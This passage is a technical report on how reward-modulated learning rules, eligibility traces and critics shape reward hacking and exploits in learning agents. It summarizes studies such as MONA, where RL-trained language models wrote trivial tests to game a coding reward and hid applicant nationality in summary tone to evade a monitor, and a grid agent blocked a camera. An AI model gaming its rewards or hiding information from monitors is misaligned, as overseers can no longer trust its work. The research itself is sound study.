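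Drift can also cancel out in behaviour. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, modelled an agent that chooses between two options according to which of two synapses produces more activity. With an exact covariance rule, the agent follows the matching law, choosing each option in proportion to the share of total reward that option provides. When Loewenstein made the subtraction of the mean 10 percent too small, the synapses grew steadily instead of settling.

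The agent's choices hardly changed, however, because both synapses drifted upward together and the choice depended on the difference between them. This result depended on a soft limit, which slows a synapse's growth more and more as it strengthens. With a hard limit, both synapses reached the maximum and the agent chose each option half the time, regardless of reward. The one-neuron agent lacks this protection because silence has no weight of its own that could grow at the same rate. Loewenstein also found that, even with soft limits, drift made the agent more sensitive to any built-in preference in the circuit that compares the two options.

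A model of the fruit fly's learning centre behaves like the case with hard limits. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (2023), simulated flies followed the matching law when the learning rule subtracted the expected reward, the expected stimulus or both. When it subtracted neither, the synapses saturated and choices no longer depended on how much reward each option gave.

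In *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning*, Robert Kerr and colleagues start instead from the view that brains probably need some learning that does not depend on reward, because they receive a great deal of new information without any. Experiments on hippocampal neurons have also found ordinary STDP with no added dopamine. Kerr and colleagues therefore ask how reward can change behaviour while this other learning is constantly running.

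Kerr and colleagues simulated an experiment in which monkeys received food when a single neuron fired fast enough, and the neuron's firing rate rose. In the simulation, synaptic strengthening and weakening balanced at the usual level of the reward signal, which kept the neuron at about 10 spikes per second. Classical R-STDP could not raise this rate because it multiplies strengthening and weakening by the same number, so if they balance at one level of reward, they balance at every level. When Kerr and colleagues gave each process its own trace and its own response to dopamine, the firing rate rose, provided that reward increased strengthening proportionally more than weakening and that the neuron fired irregularly.

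In this model, the background learning pulls the firing rate back toward its original level. When rewards stopped, the rate returned to that level, as it does in monkeys, whereas under R-max it stayed high. A habit learned from a faulty reward should therefore fade under such a rule once the reward stops, but persist under R-max.

The simulations also included a neighbouring neuron whose firing had no effect on reward. If each rewarded spike raised the average level of the reward signal, the neighbour's firing rate rose too. Experimenters have seen the same rise in monkeys, where it was sometimes larger than the rewarded neuron's, although shared inputs could also explain it. In the simulation, the neighbour's extra activity neither increased the measured reward nor did anything the designer intended.

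### An error in the reward

The same split shows how different rules respond to a misspecified reward. Write the measured reward as R = R* + d, where R* is the reward the designer would have sent if the intended outcome were easy to measure, and d is the error. With a baseline b, the average update becomes

Cov(R*, e) + Cov(d, e) + [mean(R*) + mean(d) − b] × mean(e)

Cov(d, e) measures how strongly the error d favours particular behaviours. Both kinds of rule respond to it, and it is the source of reward hacking. In the one-neuron agent, R* is 1 for the intended task and 0 for the exploit, so d is 0 for the intended task and 1.2 for the exploit. The intended reward contributes −0.25 to the covariance between reward and e, and the error contributes +0.30, for the same total of 0.05 as before.

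A reward error that is unrelated to behaviour has zero covariance with the trace. For an unbiased rule, mean(e) is also zero, so the error adds noise without changing the average update. For a biased rule, the error shifts the average update by mean(d) × mean(e). Suppose a broken sensor subtracts 2 from every reward the one-neuron agent receives. An unbiased rule still moves toward the exploit by 0.05, because the exploit still yields 0.2 more reward. The gated Hebbian update becomes 0.5 × (1.2 − 2) = −0.4, so the neuron falls silent and the agent does the intended task. A designer who didn't know about the sensor might conclude that the learning rule itself prevents the exploit.

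The 2010 experiments tested this prediction, because their constant C is an error of this kind. C was the same on every trial and favoured no behaviour, but it determined whether R-STDP neurons fired too early or too late.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score language models' answers during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models with backpropagation, removes the offset by sampling several answers to a question and subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward. This gives every question its own baseline, much like the critic that kept a separate average for each pattern.

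Suppose a checker accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones, both at random. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. After GRPO subtracts the average, only the 0.7 difference affects the direction of learning, so the model learns the same thing as it would from a perfect checker, but more slowly. Gated Hebbian learning would instead strengthen both kinds of answer, because both earn a positive reward on average.

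In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model reached 72 percent on a mathematics test even though the checker reversed its verdict on 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 76 percent when the verdicts were correct. Errors that a model can trigger were far more damaging. When a checker wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python", accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for normal training. But another model collapsed when the checker reversed 30 percent of its verdicts, so noise is not always harmless.

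### Telling drift from reward hacking

After the designer swaps the rewards, gated Hebbian learning takes the one-neuron agent from firing with probability 0.5 to firing on every trial. Its measured reward falls from 1.1 to 1.0, and its intended value falls from 0.5 to 0. The agent learns the worse behaviour even though the measured reward is correctly lower for it. This is not reward hacking, because the measured reward doesn't rise, nor is it goal misgeneralization, because the agent goes wrong in the situation it trained in.

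A designer who only watched the behaviour could easily mistake it for reward hacking, since the agent gives up the intended task and reliably performs the exploit. The designer would then look for a fault in the reward, when the fault is in the learning rule.

In the clearest cases, a record of the measured reward is enough to rule out reward hacking. When the measured reward rises during training, Gupta and Joshi use "plateau" if the true reward stalls and "divergence" if it falls. Both patterns require a rising measured reward, so reward hacking does not explain a new habit that the agent settles into while the measured reward stays flat or falls.

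Drift can also occur when measured reward rises. With the original rewards, gated Hebbian learning also takes the one-neuron agent to the exploit, and measured reward rises from 1.1 to 1.2. This behaviour meets the definition of reward hacking, but most of the movement toward the exploit came from the bias. If the exploit's reward were lowered to 0.9, an unbiased learner would move away from the exploit, but the gated Hebbian learner would still move toward it by 0.45.

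Shuffling the rewards separates the two causes. The experimenter records the traces and rewards from many trials, then pairs each trace with the reward from another trial that had the same stimulus. This removes any link between behaviour and reward but preserves the mean trace and mean reward, so any remaining average weight change is drift. For the one-neuron agent at even odds, this drift is 0.55 under gated Hebbian learning with either set of rewards, and zero under R-max. Comparing the drift with the average update from the original pairing shows how much reward contributed.

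The rewards have to be shuffled within each stimulus, because mixing them across tasks A and B would also average out the tasks' separate offsets and hide the drift that made R-STDP fail. The experimenter needs many shuffles, because noise alone will move the weights a little in any one of them, while drift moves them the same way each time.

### What a critic fixes

A good critic removes the drift, but this is an improvement only if the measured reward is right. If the critic predicts the average measured reward exactly for each stimulus, mean(S) is zero and only the covariance is left, so the agent follows its measured reward. With a baseline of 1.1, the one-neuron agent under the formerly biased rule moves by +0.05, toward the exploit, with the original rewards and by −0.05 with the swapped ones, just as it does under R-max.

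Removing the bias isn't enough for learning, either. Frémaux and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of R-max leaves it just as unbiased but makes it minimize reward.

The critic also has to be quite accurate. With a baseline b, the one-neuron agent's average update is the firing probability times the reward for firing minus b, with the subtraction done first. After the swap, the reward for firing is 1.0, so the agent moves away from the exploit only if b is above 1.0. At even odds the mean reward is 1.1, and the critic can underestimate it by up to 9 percent before the agent stops moving away. If the agent already exploits on 90 percent of trials, the mean reward is 1.02, and an underestimate of just over 2 percent is enough to keep it there. A critic that overestimates can make the agent abandon the exploit even when the exploit earns more reward, as happens with the original rewards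 and b fixed at 1.3.

Accuracy here means predicting the measured reward, including its errors. Suppose a designer supplied a critic that correctly predicted the intended reward, which averages 0.5 at even odds. The broadcast signal would then average 0.6, all of it from the error d, and would add 0.30 to the push toward the exploit. This critic would make the agent worse even though it tracks the intended outcome more closely than the measured reward does.

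A critic handles errors that are the same everywhere more easily than errors that differ between situations. After a sudden change in all rewards, a running average like the one in the 2010 simulations closes a fifth of the gap to the new reward level on each trial, so the drift soon stops. But suppose the one-neuron agent works in two rooms, with a separate weight for each, and a faulty sensor adds 0.2 to every reward in room A. The exploit's reward is 0.2 higher than the intended task's in both rooms. If the critic can't distinguish the rooms, its baseline at even odds is 1.2. The average update is then 0.5 × (1.4 − 1.2) = 0.10 in room A and 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.2) = 0 in room B.

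As the agent exploits more in room A, the shared baseline rises above 1.2 and the weight for room B begins to fall. The agent ends up using the exploit in room A and doing the intended task in room B, even though the incentive is the same in both. An unbiased rule would on average push it toward the exploit in both rooms, whatever the critic's error.

The critic also has to learn, and R-STDP can't train it because R-STDP works properly only once an accurate critic exists. Frémaux and colleagues consider this a serious objection to R-STDP as a model of the brain. They suggest that temporal-difference learning could train the critic instead, since it doesn't need a signal that averages zero. The critic's task is also easier than the agent's, because the critic predicts only one number. The agent's task involved about 100 adjustable quantities in the path-tracing example.

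Even an exact baseline removes only the drift from mean(S) × mean(e). *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied language models trained with GRPO on a coin-toss reward unrelated to the answer. Subtracting the group's average left a signal with a mean of zero and no covariance with anything the model did. The models still concentrated their probability on fewer answers. The paper attributes this to clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of each word or word fragment. These models learned by backpropagation, so drift that the reward does not favor is not unique to three-factor rules.

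## Delay, short memory and credit given to the wrong act

The one-neuron agent receives its reward as soon as it acts, but many exploits take preparation. An agent might have to cover a camera before doing something the camera would have stopped. A three-factor agent links the payoff to the preparation through its eligibility trace, and if the trace fades too soon, the agent never learns to prepare the exploit. It may fail to learn slow, legitimate tasks for the same reason.

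The worked examples in this section are calculations made for this report, not published results.

### How far back a trace reaches

The credit for an act shrinks with the trace, as exp(−delay/τ). With τ = 1 second, an act that prepares an exploit 5 seconds before the reward arrives gets exp(−5), or 0.7 percent, of the credit that an exploit rewarded immediately gets for the same reward.

Learning slows down by much more than this figure suggests. The synapse stays active during those 5 seconds, which adds noise to the trace that doesn't shrink with the delay. The number of trials needed to average out noise grows with the square of the noise relative to the signal, so the agent needs about 22,000 times as many trials as for an immediate reward. A longer trace helps up to a point, but it also picks up more unrelated activity. If that activity is random, the best time constant is twice the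 delay, provided the delay is fixed. For a 5-second delay, a 10-second trace would need about 1/800 as many trials as a 1-second trace.

A fading trace has the same effect as a discount on later rewards. Let uₛ be the term that the synapse adds to its trace at step s, for example (a − p) × x, and let b be the fraction of the trace that survives each step. When the reward Rₜ arrives, the trace contains uₜ + b uₜ₋₁ + b² uₜ₋₂ and so on. Multiplying every reward by the trace and collecting the terms that contain uₛ gives

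total update from step s = uₛ × (Rₛ + b Rₛ₊₁ + b² Rₛ₊₂ + …)

An agent trained with backpropagation can use the same discounted sum, so short memory isn't unique to three-factor rules. But the agent's designer can set the discount freely, whereas the synapses in an animal or a physical device may limit how long the trace lasts.

The discount favours whichever behaviour is rewarded sooner, so it can either protect against an exploit or encourage it. Suppose τ is 1 second, the exploit earns a reward of 2 after 5 seconds, and the intended task earns 1 after 1 second. The exploit's discounted reward is 0.013 and the task's is 0.37, so the agent learns the task. Now suppose the exploit earns only 0.2 but after 1 second, while the task earns 1 after 5 seconds. The exploit's discounted reward is then 11 times the task's, and the agent learns the exploit even though the measured reward is correctly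 higher for the task. The boat race resembles this second case because hitting targets is rewarded at once and finishing is rewarded only at the end of the course, so a short trace would have made the lagoon more attractive.

### A critic carries value backward

A critic lets the broadcast signal reinforce an act even when the reward comes after the act's trace has faded. Suppose an agent prepares an exploit, passes through five one-second stages and then receives a reward of 2. The critic starts with a value of 0 for every stage, doesn't discount, and fully corrects each error. On the first run, it learns that the fifth stage is worth 2. On the second run, the step from the fourth stage to the fifth produces a positive temporal-difference error, so the fourth stage also becomes worth 2. After five runs, the value has reached the first stage. From then on, the error arrives as soon as the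 agent prepares the exploit, before the trace of that act has faded.

Frémaux and colleagues explain in their work on spiking critics that this backward movement is less automatic in continuous time, since the error at one moment contains no direct information about earlier moments. Value still spreads backward in their model because neighbouring places activate overlapping sets of input neurons, so raising the predicted value of one place also raises that of the place just before it. When they moved a simulated animal along a straight track at constant speed toward a reward, the critic's predictions had settled by about the thirtieth trial.

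The critic has its own discount. Frémaux and colleagues suggest a time constant of a few seconds for a task such as finding a hidden platform in a pool. With a time constant of 4 seconds, a reward 5 seconds away keeps 29 percent of its value, compared with 0.7 percent for the 1-second trace alone. The designer can lengthen the critic's time constant without lengthening the trace.

A critic must also distinguish the relevant situations. If its inputs don't show whether the camera is covered, it can't assign a higher value to a covered camera, and the agent again depends on the trace. But designers usually add a critic, and give it good inputs, so that the agent can learn tasks in which the reward comes long after the act. A critic that makes this possible also lets the agent learn exploits with delayed rewards.

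### Shortening the horizon on purpose

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately shortened the horizon of agents that would otherwise learn from distant rewards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to earn the high reward. A MONA agent learns only from the reward for its current step, so a later reward can't reinforce the steps that led to it. To replace the lost foresight, an overseer judges how useful each action looks for the future and immediately adds an approval score to that action's reward.

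Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In two of them, they trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash by policy gradient in two-step episodes. In both, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used identical rewards and differed only in horizon.

In the programming setting, the model first wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests after about 500 training steps. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward than the ordinary agents but did better on separate,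 high-quality tests. The model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, so Farquhar and colleagues had told it that it was a bad programmer. They think this instruction affected what it explored.

The loan setting tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. By design, the applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor. They described the same facts more negatively for an English applicant than for a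 Welsh one, then relied on that tone when deciding. The MONA agents averaged about 0.4, and swapping the nationality label did not change their decisions.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns a reward of 1, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Farquhar and colleagues found that this exploit became more common as the agent optimized over more steps. They also trained neural networks on the task with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the released data from that study. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the exploit in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA used it in none and did the intended task in 99.9 percent.

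A short trace can have a similar effect in such a task. Suppose the honest route puts one box in the hole after 5 steps, while the exploit puts in the first box after 10 steps and the second after 15. With a time constant of 20 steps, the discounted reward is 0.78 for the honest route and 1.08 for the exploit. With a time constant of 5 steps, it is 0.37 for the honest route and 0.19 for the exploit. The preference changes at a time constant of about 10 steps. With a time constant of 1 step, even the honest route keeps only 0.7 percent of its reward, so the agent hardly learns.

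Farquhar and colleagues saw the same drawback in Camera Dropbox. When they removed the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. A short trace doesn't supply the missing foresight. A designer could add approval to a three-factor agent's signal, and it would arrive before the trace faded, but a good source of approval is hard to build. Heath trained simple classifiers to provide it in Camera Dropbox. The best run showed no reward hacking but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking in this run is weak evidence of safety.

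Approval also has to come from judging the plan, not from observing its result. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries so that this copy would use it, and the multi-step exploit returned even though the agent still optimized one step at a time.

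MONA gives up some performance even with good approval. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced AlphaGo's Move 37, which strong human players at first took for a mistake, because an overseer would not have approved the move. MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as writing code that recognizes the expected tests and returns stored answers. When Farquhar and colleagues published the method in January 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

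A trace is also a weaker safeguard than MONA's fixed horizon, because an exponential trace never reaches zero, whereas rewards beyond a fixed horizon have no direct influence on the current step. With a 1-second trace, a reward 5 seconds away can outweigh an immediate reward of 1 if it exceeds about 148. Farquhar and colleagues note that even with a fixed horizon, an agent may take the first step of a long exploit if that step brings a high reward by itself.

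A short horizon can remove an exploit that the agent has already learned. Farquhar and colleagues started a Camera Dropbox agent with a policy that always used the exploit. Training with MONA removed the exploit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, so the protection came from what the training reinforced, not merely from keeping the agent from discovering the exploit. This agent was a neural network trained with backpropagation, so the protection doesn't require a local rule.

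### Credit for coincidences

When memory is short, a reward can also reinforce behaviour that did nothing to earn it. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described giving food to hungry pigeons at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed distinctive habits. One turned counterclockwise around the cage, and another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that each bird had happened to be doing something when food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery.

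Later experiments cast doubt on this account. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the study in 1971 and recorded the birds' behaviour throughout the time between feedings. Most birds came to peck as the next feeding approached, while activities such as turning occurred earlier. Early in training, a bird usually had its head in the feeder when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that habit, but pecking replaced it. In 1985 William Timberlake and Gary Lucas also attributed such habits largely to pigeons' natural food-seeking behaviour. Skinner's birds are therefore doubtful evidence that coincidence alone can build a lasting habit.

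A learning rule can still make an agent favor one act when every act earns the same reward. Suppose the one-neuron agent earns 1.0 whether it fires or stays silent. An unbiased rule's updates average zero, but without a baseline each trial strengthens whatever the neuron has just done. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at even odds, the weight typically drifts by about 0.5 in 100 trials, which moves the firing probability to roughly 0.38 or 0.62. A baseline of 1.0 stops the drift. Backpropagation without a baseline would give the same updates, so the cause is sampling noise, not locality. The eligibility trace only determines which acts get the credit. If food arrives every 15 seconds and the trace's time constant τ is 1 second, acts in the final second before each delivery get 63 percent of the credit.

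Some local rules make a more systematic error. Suppose an agent presses a button on half its trials, and each press brings a reward of 1 after 5 seconds. The agent always turns toward the food dispenser 4 seconds after pressing, and never turns on other trials. Turning doesn't affect the reward, but it always comes 1 second before it. Consider a rule such as R-STDP, with an accurate baseline and a trace that records only joint activity and decays with a time constant of 1 second. It gives the synapse for turning an average update of 0.25 × exp(−1) = 0.092. The synapse for pressing gets 0.25 × exp(−5) = 0.0017, which is about 55 times less.

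R-max and backpropagation with a policy gradient don't make this error on average. Both compare the agent's action with the probability of that action, and here the earlier press already determined whether the agent would turn. So the misplaced credit comes from the form of the local rule, and the short trace makes it worse by favouring the later act. The agent may learn to turn toward the dispenser without first pressing the button, which earns neither measured reward nor intended value.

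### When a harmless hint becomes a reward

Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn a slow task. Such hints can themselves create exploits, as when an agent repeatedly approaches and leaves a goal to collect a bonus for each approach. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a method called potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. For moving from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, the agent receives the extra reward

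gΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where g is the discount the agent uses for later rewards. When the agent adds up these extra rewards with discount g, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is zero when the episode ends. Nothing the agent does changes this constant, so the hints leave the optimal policy as it was.

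The proof requires the learner to use the same discount as the hints. A fading trace imposes its own discount, b. To see the effect, split the first term of the extra reward into two parts:

gΦ(sₜ₊₁) = bΦ(sₜ₊₁) + (g − b)Φ(sₜ₊₁)

Under discount b, the part with bΦ(sₜ₊₁) cancels against the −Φ terms as before. What remains is −Φ(s₀) and, at every step, an additional reward of

(g − b) × Φ(sₜ₊₁)

If b is smaller than g, the agent learns as if the designer were paying it simply for being in promising states.

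A robot is waiting beside its charger. That state has a potential of 1, and every other state has 0. Docking earns a reward of 0.8 and ends the episode. The designer uses g = 0.99, and the robot takes one step per second with a 1-second trace, so b is about 0.37. Docking yields a total of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, because the robot loses the potential it had gained. Each second of waiting yields 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

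Under the designer's discount, waiting forever is worth −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the robot should dock. Under the trace's discount, waiting forever is worth −0.01/(1 − 0.37), or about −0.016, so the robot learns to stay beside the charger. After 20 seconds, it has lost as much measured reward as it would have lost by docking. One could therefore tell from the total measured reward that this is not reward hacking, even though the robot looks like an agent collecting a bonus for being close to its goal.

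The mismatch doesn't depend on how the robot assigns credit within its network. A robot trained with backpropagation and a discount of 0.37 would wait in the same way. MONA relies on this effect. At b = 0, the agent receives the full credit gΦ(sₜ₊₁) for the state it reaches. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues used the value of each state under the desired policy as the approval score. A potential can guide a short-sighted agent well if it accurately predicts the intended outcome, but one that is only a rough hint becomes a new measured reward with its own faults.

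### Matching instead of maximizing

An exploit may also become less profitable the more often the agent uses it, like a group of targets that need time to reappear. Suppose an exploit pays 2 − 1.5x when the agent chooses it on a fraction x of trials, while the intended task always pays 1. The average measured reward is

x × (2 − 1.5x) + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 + x − 1.5x²

which is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 1.17. An agent that maximizes measured reward would therefore use the exploit on a third of its trials.

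A covariance rule leads to matching instead, as Loewenstein and Seung (2006) proved for such rules in general in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*. At matching, every option the agent still chooses yields the same average reward per choice. In the example, 2 − 1.5x = 1 gives x = 2/3, so the agent uses the exploit twice as often as a maximizer would. Its average reward is 1.0, the same as it would get by never using the exploit. If the exploit has an intended value of 0 and the task an intended value of 1, the average intended value falls from 2/3 under maximizing to 1/3 under matching.

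*Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* (Loewenstein, 2010) describes how the agent gets there. When synapses change slowly, the probability pᵢ of choosing option i changes at a rate proportional to

pᵢ × (average reward for option i − overall average reward)

The probability of choosing an option rises as long as that option yields more reward than average, and stops changing when all the chosen options yield the same reward. This holds for any two-option decision-making network that learns by a covariance rule, and the network's wiring affects only the speed. If each option's reward doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it, the process leads to the better option. When Loewenstein simulated two options rewarded with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the agent shifted steadily toward the first.

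Matching and the best policy differ when a choice affects later rewards. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the best policy equalizes marginal income, the extra reward from choosing an option slightly more often, while matching equalizes average reward. At x = 2/3, the exploit still yields a reward of 1 per use, but using it more often lowers the reward from every other use, so its marginal income is 2 − 3x = 0. The covariance rule misses this loss because it occurs on later trials.

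A longer memory solves this problem. Loewenstein and Seung show that a rule maximizes reward if it adds up the covariances between the reward and all past neural activity. The table gives the intermediate cases, in which a trace fades from one choice to the next. The table's values are for an exploit whose payoff depends on a running average of past choices, with a weight of one tenth on the latest choice.

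| Trace time constant | Share of exploit choices | Average measured reward | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| current choice only | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 choice | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| 10 choices | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| 100 choices | 0.35 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| no fading | 0.33 | 1.17 | 0.67 |

In this example, a longer horizon reduces exploitation and raises measured reward because the exploit's cost comes late. A longer horizon has the opposite effect in Camera Dropbox, where the exploit's benefit comes late. A designer who shortens the horizon to prevent multi-step exploits may therefore encourage the agent to overuse exploits whose payoff diminishes.

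Matching therefore comes mainly from the short horizon. If an agent trained with backpropagation credits each choice only with its immediate reward, its average update is the same covariance, so it would also settle at 2/3. Animals often fall slightly short of matching, as did Loewenstein's simulated agent, which subtracted the mean imperfectly. In this example, that shortfall would lower the exploit's share a little and raise the average reward.

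The way a synapse estimates its average activity can cause another error. Loewenstein's 2010 paper considers replacing the average with the activity from an earlier trial, which a synapse could store locally and subtract. This works well if earlier choices barely affect the current reward. In the example, however, a recent use of the exploit lowers the current reward, and subtracting the earlier activity turns that loss into an extra push toward the exploit. If the synapse uses the previous trial's activity, the exploit's share rises to 0.74 and the average measured reward falls to 0.92, less than the agent would earn by never exploiting. R-max and backpropagation avoid this error because they subtract the probability of the current choice.

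## What spiking and neuromorphic learners have learned

Drift, misplaced credit and short memory are easy to calculate for an agent with one or two neurons. It takes experiments to find out whether they matter for an agent that plays a game or steers a robot, and many of these experiments use neuromorphic hardware or are designed for it. Neuromorphic chips have circuits that imitate spiking neurons and synapses, and they save energy by keeping each weight beside the circuit that uses it. This layout makes backpropagation awkward, because the backward pass requires storing every neuron's activity and carrying errors across the whole chip.

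The worked examples in this section are calculations made for this report, not published results.

### Learning on two kinds of chip

Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, used R-STDP to teach a prototype of the BrainScaleS-2 chip a simplified version of Pong. The chip has 32 analog neurons and 1,024 synapses. The playing field has 32 columns, each with its own input and neuron. When the ball is in a column, the matching input sends 20 spikes to all the neurons, and the paddle moves toward the column whose neuron fires most often. Aiming at the ball's column earns a reward of 1. The reward falls by 0.3 for each column of error and is zero beyond three columns. The chip keeps a separate average reward for each position of the ball, which avoids the drift that a shared average would cause.

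After 50,000 rounds, which took 25 seconds, the agent's expected reward averaged 0.79, compared with about 0.1 for random play. It aimed well enough to catch the ball in 93 percent of positions. A software simulation of the same rule took 40 minutes and used at least a thousand times as much energy. The study did not include an agent trained with backpropagation.

The chip's imperfections affected what it learned. The simulated agent stayed at chance level until Wunderlich and colleagues added noise, because a deterministic network keeps making the same choice. On the chip, random fluctuations in the circuits provided enough variation. The chip's neurons also differ permanently from one another, and the learned weights compensated for these differences. When the researchers randomly reassigned neurons to columns, the share of positions where the agent aimed well enough fell from 85 to 47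 percent. It recovered to 81 percent after another 50,000 rounds. Copying an agent's weights to another chip could therefore change its behaviour, even if the reward stays the same.

This task gives the learner almost no way to exploit the reward. No aim earns more than aiming at the ball's own column, and each update depends only on the immediate reward. The reward scores the aim rather than the catch, but the paddle moves at least twice as fast as the ball, so a good aim should normally lead to a catch. The published scores would not show any mismatch between aiming well and catching the ball, because the 93 percent is calculated from the reward.

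In *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System*, Mikaitis, Pineda García and colleagues (2018) ran Izhikevich's dopamine rule on SpiNNaker, a digital system with 18 simple processor cores per chip. A network of 1,000 neurons received 100 different stimuli in random order, and dopamine followed one of them after a delay of up to a second. After an hour of simulated time, synapses from the neurons for that stimulus were stronger than average, and the network responded to it more strongly. The system could run versions with up to 10,000 neurons and 10 million synapses in real time.

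The average weight in the network also rose, because other stimuli sometimes occurred close to the dopamine. Such misplaced credit is expected with a short trace and a broadcast signal. But the network chose no actions, and the dopamine arrived regardless of how it responded, so it could learn a false association but could not raise its reward.

### Scores beside backpropagation

*Noise-based reward-modulated learning* compares its local rule with backpropagation on three control tasks, in simulated networks of non-spiking neurons. In Reaching, the agent moves around a ring and earns more reward the closer it is to a target. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm up to a target height, and in Cartpole, it balances a pole on a moving cart. With one hidden layer of 64 or 128 neurons, the local rule reached about the same final performance as backpropagation on all three tasks, averaged over five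 runs, but learned more slowly.

At each step, the network runs once with noise in its neurons and once without. When a reward arrives, each weight changes by

Δw = η × δ × Σₜ ρₜ ξₜ xₜ / |ξₜ|²

Here δ is the reward minus a running average, ξₜ is the noise added to the neuron, |ξₜ| is the length of the whole layer's noise vector, and xₜ is the presynaptic activity. Besides δ, the rule broadcasts ρₜ, which is how much the noise raised the log-probability of the chosen action. An older rule, reward-modulated Hebbian learning, leaves out ρₜ and correlates each neuron's noise directly with the reward. Networks with two or three hidden layers hardly improved when trained with the older rule. The newer rule matched backpropagation's final performance in these networks, though the extra layers slowed its learning more than they slowed backpropagation's.

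Lemmel and Grosu (2025), in *Real-Time Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a local method on a wider range of tasks, including some that require the agent to remember what it saw. Their 32-neuron recurrent network broadcasts one temporal-difference error to all its weights and multiplies it by an eligibility trace at each weight. The traces come from RFLO, which ignores effects that pass through other neurons, and fixed random connections give each neuron its own feedback. The comparison agent used the same type of network, trained with PPO and backpropagation through time.

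| Task | Local method | PPO with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| balance a pole from noisy, incomplete readings | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| reach a target with a jointed arm | 216 | 195 |
| swim forward | 465 | 52 |
| choose between slot machines | 894 | 883 |
| choose between rewards with different delays | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| recall a recent observation | 0.54 | 0.93 |

The local method scored higher than PPO on 11 of the 17 tasks in this set of results, tied on three, and scored lower on three. Each score is the median, over five runs, of the best test result in each run. Using each run's best result favours an agent whose performance fluctuates, and the local agent's varied a lot because it learned from a single stream of experience.

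We can learn little about the learning rule from this comparison, because PPO also collects and uses experience differently. PPO's scores also depended heavily on the setup. In a second set of results, also with 32 neurons, PPO scored 16 on the arm task instead of 195. PPO did better on long memory in that set, scoring 1.00 to the local method's 0.32 when the agent had to remember one bit for 64 steps. Lemmel and Grosu still report that their method remembered better than backpropagation, apparently based on a separate comparison with another type of recurrent network.

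In DeepSea, the agent has to accept small penalties on the way to a distant reward. In the longest version, the local method's median score was 0.99 and PPO's was 0.00. So a local rule doesn't always make an agent worse at searching, and if the distant reward had been an exploit, the local agent would usually have found it while the PPO agent would usually have missed it.

In a cleaner comparison, Lemmel and Grosu replaced the random feedback with exact feedback and kept the rest of the agent the same. Random feedback, which assigns credit less accurately, lowered the reward on some tasks but often made no significant difference. Agents with similar scores may still have behaved differently, especially if a task has several good solutions.

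Atari games are a harder test, and some contain bugs that a learner can exploit, such as the million-point bug in Q\*bert. In 2020 Bellec and colleagues trained spiking networks on them with e-prop, which combines local traces with a separate learning signal for each neuron. Lemmel and Grosu consider e-prop the spiking method most similar to RFLO, and note that its successes in reinforcement learning involve only discrete actions, such as pressing one of several buttons. E-prop's learning signals carry more information than a single broadcast reward, so its success on Atari doesn't show that a broadcast reward alone would be enough.

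### One reward shared by many neurons

A single broadcast reward works poorly in large networks because each neuron's effect on the reward is buried in the effects of all the others. Suppose a network has N neurons, each fires on half of all trials independently of the rest, and every spike adds 1 to the reward. After subtracting the average reward, a neuron changes its weight in proportion to

(R − mean(R)) × (a − 0.5)

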